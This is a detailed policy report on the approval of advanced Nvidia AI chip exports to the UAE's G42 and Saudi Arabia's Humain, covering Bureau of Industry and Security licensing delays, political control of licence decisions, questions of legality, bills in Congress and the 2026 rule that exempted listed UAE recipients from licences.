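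Over the life of the deal, G42 could have bought computing power equal to 1 million to 1.5 million H100s. Bloomberg's sources put this at about four times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed the company. They must have been comparing it with the 320,000 chips available to a validated end user, since the deal's total was at least 20 times the basic national allocation.

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, led the push for the agreement. He spent several days in the UAE before Trump's visit and met Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman. Tahnoon had travelled to Washington in March, partly to ask for easier access to Nvidia chips.

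The draft left some of its most important terms undecided. Reuters' sources said that a working group, which the two governments had yet to create, would settle the security requirements and define what counted as an advanced chip, according to Malay Mail (2025). They also described a commitment by G42 to build a similar facility in the United States for every one it built in the UAE. One source said that opposition within the US government had grown over the previous day.

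Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled the campus on 15 May. The Commerce Department's announcement, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), described a five-gigawatt site, beginning with one gigawatt, that G42 would build and several US companies would help to operate. It did not give the number of chips. The UAE promised strict measures against diversion, and the two governments agreed to improve checks on who used the computing power, which they reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, spoke of "strong security guarantees", but the department did not publish them. Two weeks later the UAE's ambassador gave a smaller near-term target of 200 megawatts in 2026 (Al Otaiba, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, 2025).

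Saudi Arabia's announcements that week were smaller commercial deals. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia was to supply Humain with 18,000 of its newest chips. According to SceneNow's *Humain to Import 18,000 Nvidia AI Chips for New Data Centres*, Humain had Saudi approval to import them for data centres in Riyadh and Dammam but still needed US clearance.

### Why the chips did not flow

Officials disagreed over whether the United States had asked for enough in return for the chips. Before Trump's trip, the plan was at one point to approve about 100,000 chips a year for the UAE, according to the Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025). The figure then rose to as many as 500,000. Some officials thought Washington had received too little for the increase, particularly on the UAE's ties to China, and that the May agreement's security conditions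 were not detailed enough. Pentagon officials had long doubted that G42 would separate completely from China.

Legislators raised similar objections. A group of Senate Democrats called the Gulf deals "a breathtaking rollback of export control restrictions" and asked for guardrails against leaks to China and Russia. Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on competition with China, wanted "scrutiny and verifiable guardrails" before any more agreements went ahead.

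That May, two researchers told The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, what such guardrails would have to do. Janet Egan, of the Center for a New American Security, thought inspections and location tracking could keep smuggling under control. She worried more about Chinese users renting the chips through shell companies, because even in the United States cloud providers had no duty to investigate their customers in depth. Georgia Adamson, whose research on G42's Chinese holdings came out later that year, had visited an Emirati data centre and found many of its controls robust. But she warned that the terms of the new deal were unclear and that exported chips would be hard to get back.

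The dispute came to centre on whether G42 should own chips at all. A few weeks after the trip, Lutnick told legislators that allies could buy AI chips "provided they're run by an approved American data center operator" and an approved American company also ran the cloud service. The 400,000 chips a year meant for US companies could meet that test, but G42's 100,000 would not if G42 ran them itself. In July the Wall Street Journal reported that the Commerce Department did not plan to approve any chips for G42, while Sacks kept pressing for the sales. Middle East Eye's summary of that report, *US officials do not want to sell advanced AI chips to company*, added that Trump would have the final say.

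Both sides used Huawei as evidence. The Chinese company had offered Emirati customers a few thousand of its older Ascend 910B chips and remote access to better systems in China. Sacks and his allies took the offer as a reason to approve American sales quickly, before Huawei could win the market. Other officials thought such a small offer showed that Huawei had little to sell. By July, Huawei had made little progress in the UAE.

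By the autumn, Lutnick was also demanding that the UAE finalise its plans for its $1.4 trillion investment pledge, which it had not broken down into projects, before he released the chips. investingLive (2025), summarising another Wall Street Journal report, described both Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as frustrated by the delay. The agreement required the UAE to match the value of the chips it received with investment in the United States, dollar for dollar. That condition has no obvious connection with the regional stability test that reviewers apply to AI chips, and it does nothing to prevent diversion. But it gave Lutnick a reason to hold back licences that Sacks wanted him to issue.

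### The first licences go to American companies

In early October, Bloomberg reported that BIS had recently issued licences for several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for the UAE. The licences covered American companies operating there, including Oracle, but not G42. A US official said the approvals followed concrete Emirati plans to invest an equal amount. Further licences would depend partly on how the UAE's investment plans developed. Some Emirati officials were already frustrated with the pace. Talks with Saudi Arabia were moving more slowly, according to Middle East Eye's *US approves AI chip exports to UAE*.

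Microsoft disclosed on 3 November that the Commerce Department had also approved licences for it in September, under what the company called "updated and stringent technology safeguards". Fortune's *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025) pointed out that Trump had said the most advanced chips would stay in the United States. The new licences allowed Microsoft to supply GB300s equivalent to 60,400 A100s. If the company made the conversion by TPP, that means about 7,500 chips, far fewer than the announced figure might suggest.

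Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had been close to running out of computing capacity in the UAE before the approvals, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025). Smith expected G42 to get its own licences eventually but would not predict when.

G42 argued that it already had the protections the Americans wanted. A spokesperson called its security "gold-standard" and said the company had built it to exceed licence conditions. Semafor reported that G42 used only Western hardware in its Emirati data centres and did not let Chinese nationals work there. It kept the computers separate from the security cameras and cooling systems so that an attacker could not enter through less protected equipment. G42 also monitored the machines for changes in computing load that might mean a customer was training a dangerously powerful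 model. This description comes largely from the company itself. If it is accurate, G42 had few improvements left to offer and would have found it hard to win over officials who distrusted its owners.

### The approvals for G42 and Humain

On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it had approved G42 and Humain to each receive the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, was visiting Washington at the time and had just raised his country's investment pledge from $600 billion to $1 trillion. The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025) reported that the US and Saudi Arabia also signed an AI partnership covering the supply of advanced semiconductors.

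The decision allowed G42 to receive chips under its own name, only months after Commerce officials had reportedly ruled that out. The department did not explain the change in its statement. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), an analysis critical of the administration's later concessions to the UAE, linked the approval to Emirati progress on investment and noted the Trump family's business ties with Sheikh Tahnoon. G42 called the approval a "pivotal transition from planning to deployment". Its representative in the talks, Talal Al Kaissi, told Semafor he would be back in Washington within days because the campus would need many more chips.

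The department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and said that BIS would monitor compliance. It also said that BIS "is engaging" with the companies about the requirements (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, Bloomberg), which suggests that the parties were still settling at least some details after the announcement. According to Just Security's analysis, export licences for chips in the UAE also carried a condition limiting Chinese companies' ability to use the chips remotely.

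The rest is not public. The department has not released the text of the conditions, and its statement does not tell outsiders:

- how the companies must check their customers, and whether they may serve the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms
- what they must report to BIS, and how often
- whether American inspectors or independent auditors can enter the data centres
- what happens to chips already installed if a company breaks its promises
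- when the chips may be delivered.

There are good reasons to keep secret any details of a site's defences that would help an attacker, but the case for keeping the general standards secret is weaker. Soliman, who favours the sales, urged the department in his memo for the Middle East Institute to publish its requirements and a timetable so that chipmakers and data-centre operators could plan. Critics of the sales want the same information so they can judge whether the safeguards are as rigorous as the department described.

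### What reached the Gulf

Humain received its first chips within six weeks of the announcement. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said on 29 December that they had arrived, according to Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025). The UAE, which was covered by the same announcement, waited much longer. SceneNow's *UAE Receives First Batch of US AI Chips as $1.4T Partnership Expands* (2026) reported that Al Otaiba told a US technology conference in May 2026 that a first batch had arrived. UAE Preferred's *UAE Advances AI Ambitions with First Nvidia Chip Shipment* (2026) linked the delivery to G42 and Stargate UAE. Nobody has publicly explained the difference in timing. War with Iran disrupted Gulf ports in 2026, but it doesn't explain the delay before the fighting began.

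The published figures mix several units, and some cover more than one country:

| Date | Stage | Buyer | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Reported plan | US companies in the UAE, and G42 | 500,000 chips a year, including 100,000 for G42 | Hawkins and colleagues |
| May 2025 | Announced | Humain | 18,000 | Fortune |
| September 2025 | Licensed | Microsoft in the UAE | Equivalent of 60,400 A100s, or about 7,500 GB300s | Microsoft |
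| October 2025 (reported) | Licensed | Oracle and other US companies in the UAE | Several billion dollars' worth | NDTV |
| November 2025 | Announced | Humain, for Saudi Arabia and the United States | Up to 600,000 over three years | Middle East AI News |
| November 2025 | Authorised | G42 and Humain | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each | Commerce Department |
| December 2025 | Delivered | Humain | First shipment, number not given | Saudi Gazette |
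| May 2026 (reported) | Delivered | UAE | First batch, number not given | SceneNow |

G42's approval covered about a third of one year's share under the May plan. Humain's approval fell much further short of its 600,000-chip target, but that comparison exaggerates the gap because the chips Humain installs in the United States need no export licence. The exact size of the companies' licence applications is not public. The filing dates are not public either, so outsiders cannot tell whether BIS met its 90-day limit.

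### What the delay bought and what it cost

Supporters of the review can point to what Gulf companies gave up while they waited. G42 broke with its Chinese suppliers and accepted binding security terms in its partnership with Microsoft while its access to American chips depended on Washington's goodwill. Microsoft had commercial reasons to complain about the licensing conditions, but it credited its approvals to its work to meet them. The licences could also limit Chinese remote access, which the EAR did not yet control in general. In May 2025 the White House had agreed to the outline of a very large sale before settling its security terms. If Commerce had approved the chips immediately, as Sacks wanted, BIS would have had much less leverage over conditions written afterwards.

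This case is strongest for 2023 and 2024, when G42 made changes that outsiders could at least partly observe. It is weaker for the second half of 2025, because the new conditions are secret and Lutnick used part of that time to press for investment. Emirati investment in the US may help the American economy, but it does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Abu Dhabi.

Supporters of faster approval argue that the UAE had done much of what Washington asked, yet still faced a new review in 2024, new caps in January 2025 and, after a presidential promise that May, a further demand in the autumn. Other governments deciding whether to give up Chinese equipment could reasonably conclude that doing so would not guarantee them American chips. Rachel Ziemba, a geopolitical risk analyst, blamed some of the delay on "bandwidth issues" in the administration, and argued that if it was serious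 about selling American AI systems, it had to let countries buy them. Soliman noted that an AI chip is at the front of the market only briefly, so a buyer who waits six months for permission gets less from the same investment.

The evidence of frustration is stronger than the evidence of lasting damage. While G42 waited, it built up computing capacity in the United States and developed relationships with the American chip companies AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm rather than turning to Huawei. The Stargate UAE campus also wasn't ready for many more chips. A satellite image from November 2025 showed its first two buildings only partly constructed, and Epoch AI did not expect them to operate until December 2026. Microsoft had more immediate reason to worry about the months before its September approval because its data centres were already running.

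## Has the review inside the executive branch worked as designed?

The review has not consistently worked as designed. In early 2025, BIS put many new applications on hold while political appointees reviewed them, a step not in the formal procedure. Officials later told reporters that the head of BIS could veto almost any licence. The administration denies that tighter control created a backlog, and BIS's average processing time has stayed below the 90-day limit. Most of the evidence concerns export licences in general, and it does not follow any Gulf chip application from filing to decision.

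### The pause in early 2025

The hold began in early February 2025, a few weeks after President Trump returned to office. James Rockas, then the acting under secretary in charge of BIS, was leading an unannounced review of licence applications, three people told Export Compliance Daily for *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses*. Some new applications showed the status "Hold Without Action" on the website where exporters track them, and Rockas asked to examine many himself. He had contributed to Project 2025, a conservative plan for reorganising the federal government. Its chapter on Commerce proposed that the under secretary, rather than a lower-ranking official, take the lead when departments disagree about a licence.

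Robert Burkett, BIS's chief of staff, replaced Rockas late that month, and the bureau began to release some applications. Lawyers believed it was still holding the more sensitive ones. Bloomberg later saw photographs of a licensing officer's written instructions, which showed that a pause was still in effect in March. In August, a US official told Reuters that the backlog was the longest in more than three decades, according to a reprint by Marine Link.

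In letters to every member of the Senate Banking Committee, a former senior export control official made the most serious allegation about this period: that staff were printing out applications on which all the agencies had already agreed and giving them to the acting under secretary, Rockas, "to personally decide the outcome". The official called this a direct violation of ECRA. Export Compliance Daily saw one of the letters but did not report how many applications Rockas decided or whether he reversed any. It is therefore unclear from its article whether he overrode three other departments by rejecting applications or only delayed applications that he then approved.

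The former official received no replies. Senator Andy Kim and a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner told the newsletter that the two senators, both Democrats on the committee, had not known about the pause.

### Fewer staff

The fullest account of what followed is Bloomberg's investigation *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (April 2026), which Transport Topics also ran as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. Bloomberg spoke to more than 20 people familiar with BIS, all of whom asked for anonymity. It also used employees' LinkedIn profiles, the bureau's website, and figures from the federal personnel office and the Semiconductor Industry Association.

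The staffing findings are the best supported because they rest on records as well as interviews. Nearly a fifth of the staff of Export Administration, the part of BIS that writes rules and handles licences, had left. BIS overall had lost 101 people since 2024, or 19 percent. Ten of the 12 most senior posts in Export Administration had changed hands since the start of 2025, and the director responsible for semiconductor licences was among those who left. According to some sources, at least 15 licensing officers had also left. Even before most of these departures, former officials told Export Compliance Daily that BIS was "one employee deep" in many technical areas.

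The bureau was poorly prepared for such losses. It had done no long-term workforce planning since 2016, as Export Compliance Daily reported in *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025). BIS officials told GAO that volatile budgets discouraged them from forecasting beyond the next annual request.

Congress has since raised BIS's budget by 23 percent for fiscal 2026, with most of the increase going to enforcement jobs. BIS has asked for another $215 million for 2027, which would more than double its enforcement team, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). New agents may find more smuggled chips, but they do not process licence applications.

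Gulf sales are particularly demanding for a smaller staff. *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing* (Tom's Hardware) reports that officials must negotiate each case individually because chip purchases have to be matched with investment in the United States.

### How slow has licensing become?

Bloomberg reported that certain chip licences took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, roughly double the 38-day average for all licences in fiscal 2023. The two figures measure different things. The 76-day figure came from members of the Semiconductor Industry Association, which was lobbying for faster approvals, and covered chips bound for allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. The 38-day figure came from BIS records and covered everything from firearms to supercomputers, for all destinations, over a full year. A person familiar with the bureau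 told Bloomberg that chips for allied countries need a licence only if they could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a US blacklist. If so, the association's sample contained unusually sensitive cases.

The Bureau of Industry and Security later published figures that allow a better comparison. They put its average review time at 60 days in 2024 and 62 days in 2025. Nearly all the increase since 2023 had therefore happened by the end of 2024, while Biden was still president. Critics often leave out 2024. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China industry survey* (2026), for example, compares 2025 with 2023.

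The official average can also leave out long delays, because it covers only applications that BIS has finished processing. An application that has been on hold for a year does not affect the average until BIS decides it. Exporters report much longer reviews. CSIS, a Washington think tank, surveyed technology exporters between January and March 2026 for *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. Of those who answered the question about review times, 56 percent reported an average of more than 180 days.

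| Source | Period | Licences covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | Fiscal 2023 | All | Average of 38 days |
| BIS | 2024 | All | Average of 60 days |
| Industry data in Bloomberg | First half of 2025 | Certain chips for allied countries | Average of 76 days |
| BIS | 2025 | All | Average of 62 days |
| CSIS | Early 2026 | Those of up to 31 exporters, mostly large semiconductor firms | 56 percent report averages above 180 days |

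The CSIS sample is small, and frustrated companies were probably more likely to respond. Many respondents sell to China, where delays seem to be longest. Among the seven respondents for whom China was not a primary market, the median was 135 days, still well over the limit. CSIS did not report separate results for the Gulf. The latest official figures are BIS's for 2025, so there is no comparable average yet for autumn 2026.

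Bloomberg's sources also said BIS processed about 25 percent fewer licences in 2025, while official totals show a fall of roughly 20 percent since fiscal 2023. The person familiar with the bureau attributed the fall partly to a 43-day government shutdown and a 15 percent drop in applications.

Those two causes could account for the whole decline. If BIS received 15 percent fewer applications and processed none for 43 days, it would complete about 75 percent as many as the year before. But applications that arrived during the shutdown would then still be waiting, which is hard to reconcile with the denial that a backlog exists. The shutdown also can't explain the delays that companies and officials described in the summer of 2025, because it didn't begin until the last quarter of that year. Slow licensing may have caused some of the drop in applications, since several firms told CSIS they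 had stopped pursuing certain sales because the waits were unpredictable.

### Who has the final word?

BIS handles more than a hundred licences a day, many of them routine, and earlier under secretaries rarely intervened in individual cases. Several people told Bloomberg that Jeffrey Kessler, the current under secretary, has insisted since 2025 on being able to review and veto nearly every licence. He reportedly has a computer system that lets him block any of them. At five minutes each, a hundred applications would take him more than eight hours, so he probably can't examine most of them closely. His power mainly affects the applications he blocks and those delayed while they wait for his review.

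When companies complain about delays, Kessler reportedly tells them to call him to get a licence approved. That helps firms with good connections. Several companies told CSIS that they had hired law firms with personal ties to BIS officials just to learn the status of an application.

According to Bloomberg's sources, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also often demands the final word, and has delayed both chip licences and staff travel. In 2025 he similarly held back chips for the UAE while he pressed for its investment plans. *Lutnick's Shouting and Grandstanding Is P\*\*\*ing Off Insiders*, in the Daily Beast, repeated a single anonymous official's claim to Politico that Commerce employees needed his explicit approval to speak to other agencies. If that is right, State, Defense and Energy would have had trouble getting Commerce's analysis of a difficult case.

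The person familiar with BIS's operations told Bloomberg that the account of Lutnick's involvement was false. The person acknowledged that the administration had taken more control of the bureau's work but denied that this had caused a backlog, and described many of those who left as disgruntled employees unwilling to change how they worked. The Commerce Department declined to comment, so both the main allegations and the detailed replies come from anonymous sources.

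### The case for political control

The White House argues that closer control has restored proper scrutiny. Its spokesman, Kush Desai, told Bloomberg that the government had stopped "lackadaisically rubberstamping decisions" that affect national and economic security. BIS approved 85 percent of the applications it processed in fiscal 2023. The bureau says the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, its main export blacklist, mostly for the Chinese firms Huawei and SMIC. From April to December 2025, BIS granted 16. The first count covers four years and the second nine months, and the figures do not show how sensitive the earlier exports were, but the different lengths of the periods cannot explain such a large drop.

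If civil servants had become too willing to approve sales to Chinese companies, a president had good reason to put his own appointees in charge, because he answers to voters for the result and civil servants don't. The argument is especially strong for the Gulf, where a single approval can affect an alliance, a huge investment programme and competition with China. A licensing officer can judge whether a chip meets a technical threshold but has no mandate to decide policy towards Abu Dhabi.

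Nazak Nikakhtar, who carried out the duties of BIS under secretary in Trump's first term, praised Kessler for replacing Biden's national chip caps with confidential case-by-case conditions, including in the Saudi and Emirati agreements. She considered the new conditions more stringent. In *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, Timura and Toussaint (2026) advised companies that linking a sale to the administration's priorities, such as spreading American AI technology abroad, might now help them obtain licences they could not get before.

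None of this requires the under secretary to control routine licences. CSIS recommended that career staff decide more of the low-risk cases so that senior officials could concentrate on the sensitive ones. Senior officials would still review a large order from G42, but career staff would decide a small order of ordinary chips for a Japanese factory.

### Is it legal?

ECRA does not forbid political appointees to decide licences. Congress gave the power to the president, who exercises it mainly through the Secretary of Commerce, and BIS officials act on the secretary's behalf. A secretary who insists on deciding a case himself is using his own authority. The former official's claim of a direct violation was therefore too sweeping, at least if it meant that no appointee may review an agreed application. The law does, however, set some standards for how officials reach a decision:

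| Requirement | Where it appears | How the reported practice compares |
|---|---|---|
| Use controls only as far as national security or significant foreign policy aims require | ECRA, statement of policy | Strained if Commerce withholds a licence mainly to obtain investment |
| Give the appropriate agencies a part in decisions | ECRA, section on licensing | Permitted if they review the case; strained if one official can quietly reverse what they agreed |
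| Decide quickly, tell applicants where their case stands and give reasons for a denial | ECRA, section on licensing | Strained by long, unexplained holds |
| Charge no fee for considering an application | ECRA, section on licensing | Probably permitted, since the Gulf investment is not a payment to the government for the licence |
| Process applications within about 30 days | ECRA, as a non-binding "sense of Congress" | Missed on average, as it was in 2023 |
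| Decide a case or refer it to the president within 90 days | Executive Order 12981 and part 750 of the EAR | Broken when BIS holds a case for longer without a valid reason to stop the clock |

An under secretary who objects to a sale that State, Defense and Energy all support can take the case to the Operating Committee. A silent veto seems hard to reconcile with that procedure, because the other departments may never learn there is a decision to appeal.

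An indefinite hold leaves an exporter worse off than a refusal, because the exporter has no decision to appeal. But an appeal may not offer much protection. Under the regulations, appeals go to the under secretary, so if Kessler, who holds that post, had refused an application himself, he would be reviewing his own decision.

BIS, CSIS and Senator Elizabeth Warren all describe the 90-day limit as statutory, although the number comes from Clinton's order and part 750. CSIS says that ECRA codified the order. On a narrower reading, ECRA only kept existing orders and regulations in force until the president changed them, so Trump could lengthen the limit without Congress. Either way, BIS breaks the current rules if it holds an application past the limit for an internal policy review, which is not a permitted reason to stop the clock. Only 22 percent of CSIS's respondents reported average waits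 within the limit, although some of the others may have counted days when the clock had properly stopped.

That exception could matter a great deal for the Gulf. If BIS stopped counting the days while the US negotiated security terms with the UAE in 2025, G42 could have waited many months without BIS missing a deadline.

### What members of Congress have tried

In April 2026, Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican who used to chair the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced H.R. 8284, the *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act*. It deals mainly with "is-informed" letters, in which BIS privately tells a company it needs a licence for a particular item, customer or destination. These letters let BIS act quickly, without publishing a rule, but other exporters may not know the requirement exists.

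McCaul's bill would require BIS to put licence applications under such letters through the same interagency process as other applications. In June, he also offered the proposal as an amendment to a larger House bill. Under that version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (McCaul, 2026), a letter would expire 60 days after BIS issued a licence under it, unless the bureau published the letter or a regulation setting out its terms. Because the 60 days would start only when BIS issued a licence, a letter could stay secret indefinitely if BIS granted no licences under it.

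BIS would also have to publish the standards that licensing officers apply under a presumption of denial, and send them to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees a week before publication. McCaul presented the bill as a way to keep critical technology from US adversaries (Office of Rep. Michael McCaul, *McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup*, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43 to 1. In late August, the legislation tracker Modern Action still listed that vote as the latest action. Senators Kevin Cramer, a Republican, and Andy Kim introduced a bill with the same name in June (Bennet, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security*, 2026).

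McCaul's June text would do little about the problems Bloomberg's sources described. It has no penalty for missing the 90-day limit and does not stop an under secretary from holding an application that the other departments support. Its reference to "the same interagency process" helps only if that process is working. H.R. 8289, a bill from the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, that the committee passed in April, aims more directly at delays. The House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks Issues Statement on Passage of Democratic Export Control Bills* describes it as ensuring "expeditious processing" of licence applications.

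Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked Commerce for the missing facts on 29 July 2026. In a letter to Lutnick and Kessler on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2026), she requested answers by 12 August on:

- how many employees had left BIS since Trump took office, and how many it had replaced
- how many applications BIS had received, compared with the number it had processed
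- whether Lutnick and Kessler were personally reviewing applications, and in what circumstances
- whether the committees that settle disputes between departments were meeting regularly.

The second answer would show whether a backlog exists, which the average processing time cannot. The last would show whether the other departments still have a working way to appeal. Warren also asked for BIS's 2024 annual report, which could help explain why licensing had already slowed so much before Trump returned to office.

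By the end of 2026, people were also making similar complaints about enforcement. Commerce investigators examining suspicious exports of Nvidia chips in 2025 were so frustrated by interference from Lutnick and others that they began sending cases to the FBI, according to CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026). Commerce says it has been "aggressively enforcing its rules", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). BIS reported about $324 million in penalties for 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. Both accounts could be true, since penalties come from cases that investigators finished. Lutnick is due to testify about Nvidia on 17 December. Democrats, who take control of both chambers in January, are already investigating how the administration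 licensed Nvidia's sales to China, according to MLex's *US scrutiny of Nvidia AI chip exports to continue despite Huang's resignation*.

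## What changed when a general rule replaced licences for the UAE?

The delays of 2024 and 2025 mattered because Gulf buyers needed a licence for the most powerful AI chips. That requirement ended for the largest buyers in the UAE on 10 July 2026. Under a rule that BIS published four days later, the UAE government, G42 and eight American technology companies can receive any number of AI chips in the UAE without a licence. Officials no longer examine each of these sales or attach conditions to it. In November, BIS reimposed control over one use of the chips, supplying computing power to Chinese companies. Saudi buyers still need licences.

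### A new country group and a list of names

BIS moved the UAE out of country groups D:3 (chemical and biological weapons) and D:4 (missiles) and into A:5, the group for close partners. The UAE is the first Arab country in A:5, according to *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026).

Much of the change is unrelated to AI. An American manufacturer can now take a drone that BIS controls for missile technology reasons to a trade fair in Abu Dhabi under a licence exception. BIS also dropped special restrictions on goods for Emirati rockets and drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres, and on Americans who support such projects.

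Removing the UAE from Country Group D:4 would by itself have ended the AI chip licence requirement for every ordinary buyer in the country, because the requirement applied to the UAE only as a member of that group. BIS instead kept the requirement by naming the UAE specifically, and exempted the recipients on a new list, Supplement No. 8 to part 740 of the EAR. The exemption applies only if the final recipient and all end users are on the list.

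The same list determines who in the UAE can use Strategic Trade Authorization (STA). This licence exception lets exporters send close partners certain military items, satellites and sensitive industrial equipment without applying each time. Recipients in A:5 countries can generally use it, but in the UAE only those approved by name can. The Federal Register text sorts recipients as follows:

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | STA | Limits |
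|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | Excludes state-owned companies, contractors and grantees |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | No expiry date |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | Expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise |
| MGX | No | No | BIS intends to review its licence applications favourably |
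| Other companies | No | No | Can ask BIS to add them |

The Emirati armed forces can therefore obtain Nvidia GB300 chips without the usual regional stability test. The American companies also received the Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) licence exception so that they could bring in thermal cameras and other equipment for securing data centres.

MGX, the state-backed investor, is in a weaker position than G42. MGX's suppliers must still apply for licences, and the Defense Department can still object to the applications. BIS promised to review them favourably, but Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that this promise appears only in the rule's introduction, not in the regulations.

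G42's approval is also narrower than those of the American companies, because it does not automatically cover every subsidiary. BIS named G42, its cloud company and Core42, but not Khazna, which runs G42's data centres. Exporters may therefore need to make sure that one of the named companies receives and uses the chips.

Some press reports described the whole rule as making sensitive goods licence-free. They were partly right, because a listed recipient needs neither a licence nor an exception for AI chips. For drones and satellites, Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* is right to object that BIS left the underlying controls in place and only widened access to exceptions for recipients it approves by name.

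### G42's deadline

G42 and Core42 have 270 days from the rule's effective date to "become U.S. companies". If they don't, they must apply again to keep their status. Morgan Lewis notes that BIS did not define the phrase. It could mean registering a parent company in Delaware, moving the headquarters or selling most of the shares to Americans, and these would have very different effects on who controls the chips.

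Emirati officials have indicated that they intend the last of these. The Jerusalem Post reported in July, citing the Wall Street Journal's sources, that G42 plans to become a US company owned mainly by US investors. Just Security expects this to give the US government more oversight of G42's operations. American owners would also have more to lose from breaking US export law, although the machines would still be in Abu Dhabi and subject to Emirati law.

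Even a successful sale might not be enough for G42 to keep its status. The introduction to the rule suggests that G42 keeps it if the company becomes American in time, but the regulation itself ends the authorisation on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice to the contrary. The Commerce Department can therefore decide whether G42 has done enough, which restores some of the leverage the department lost when it stopped issuing licences.

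Expiry would stop new licence-free deliveries but would not bring back chips that had already arrived, so G42 has a reason to take as many as it can before April. Construction probably limits G42 more than the law does. The 200 megawatts that the UAE hoped to open in 2026 could power about 70,000 GB300s, twice the number the Commerce Department authorised for G42 in November 2025.

### How BIS adds a recipient

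A company that wants to join the list asks BIS for an advisory opinion, which is normally a written answer to a question about how the rules apply. The Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS then has five days to tell the company. BIS says it will consider US national security and foreign policy, and the company's compliance record.

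On paper, this is hardly faster than an uncontested licence, which takes 39 days if everyone uses the full time allowed. It saves time later, because the company's suppliers do not have to apply again for each order.

Defense and Energy have no stated role in decisions about the UAE list, although either can take an ordinary licence case as far as the president. The national security adviser can pass on the Pentagon's concerns about the list, but only the Secretary of Commerce has a vote, and BIS provided no appeal for departments that disagree. Fewer officials therefore take part in a decision covering all of a company's future orders than in one covering a single shipment.

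### What a licence did that the rule does not

Suppose G42 orders 100,000 GB300s in January 2027. A year earlier, the exporter would have had to send BIS a purchase order and wait for four departments to consider it. Under the general rule, the exporter has to check the list and make sure no other restriction applies.

| | With a licence | With a place on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Before shipment | The departments review the sale | The exporter checks the recipient and end users |
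| Quantity | The amount in the licence | No limit |
| Conditions | BIS can write them for the particular buyer and site | None for the buyer or site |
| What the government learns | The order, the parties and the intended use, in advance | Mainly what it later asks companies to show it |
| If the government loses confidence | BIS can revoke the licence | BIS can amend the list |

The missing conditions matter most for remote access and theft. As Just Security pointed out, the limits on Chinese companies' remote use of chips in the UAE no longer applied once the buyers stopped needing licences. BIS also did not make a recipient's place on the list depend on how well it protects AI models from theft. G42 may keep its existing safeguards by choice, and its security agreement with Microsoft is a separate commitment, but US officials who find a weakness can no longer cite a breach of a licence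 condition.

BIS did not explain in the rule what happens to the conditions on chips it had already licensed. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Eases Export Controls on the UAE* (2026) advised exporters to check promptly whether they could restructure licensed shipments and pending applications to use a licence exception. A company that still had chips to deliver had good reason to look for a similar way to avoid its licence conditions.

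The government also has less information about where the chips go. Exporters using STA must meet certification, notification and record-keeping conditions, and they still file details of each export in the government's electronic system. BIS attached no such special conditions to the licence-free chips. A server shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to Abu Dhabi also doesn't pass through US customs.

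BIS expects the rule to save exporters about 50 licence applications a year, compared with roughly 30,500 applications in 2025. It put the saving at $950 and classed the rule as not significant for White House regulatory review. The number of applications understates the effect on chip exports, because one application can cover tens of thousands of chips.

### The limits that remain

A place on the list does not override part 744 of the EAR, which restricts exports according to the buyer and the use. Three of its limits already applied in July:

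- A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country needs a licence for AI chips wherever it operates, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed.
- An exporter may need a licence if it knows, or has reason to know, that a buyer will use chips to train an AI model for such a company and that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.
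- Americans may need a licence to provide services that support such training.

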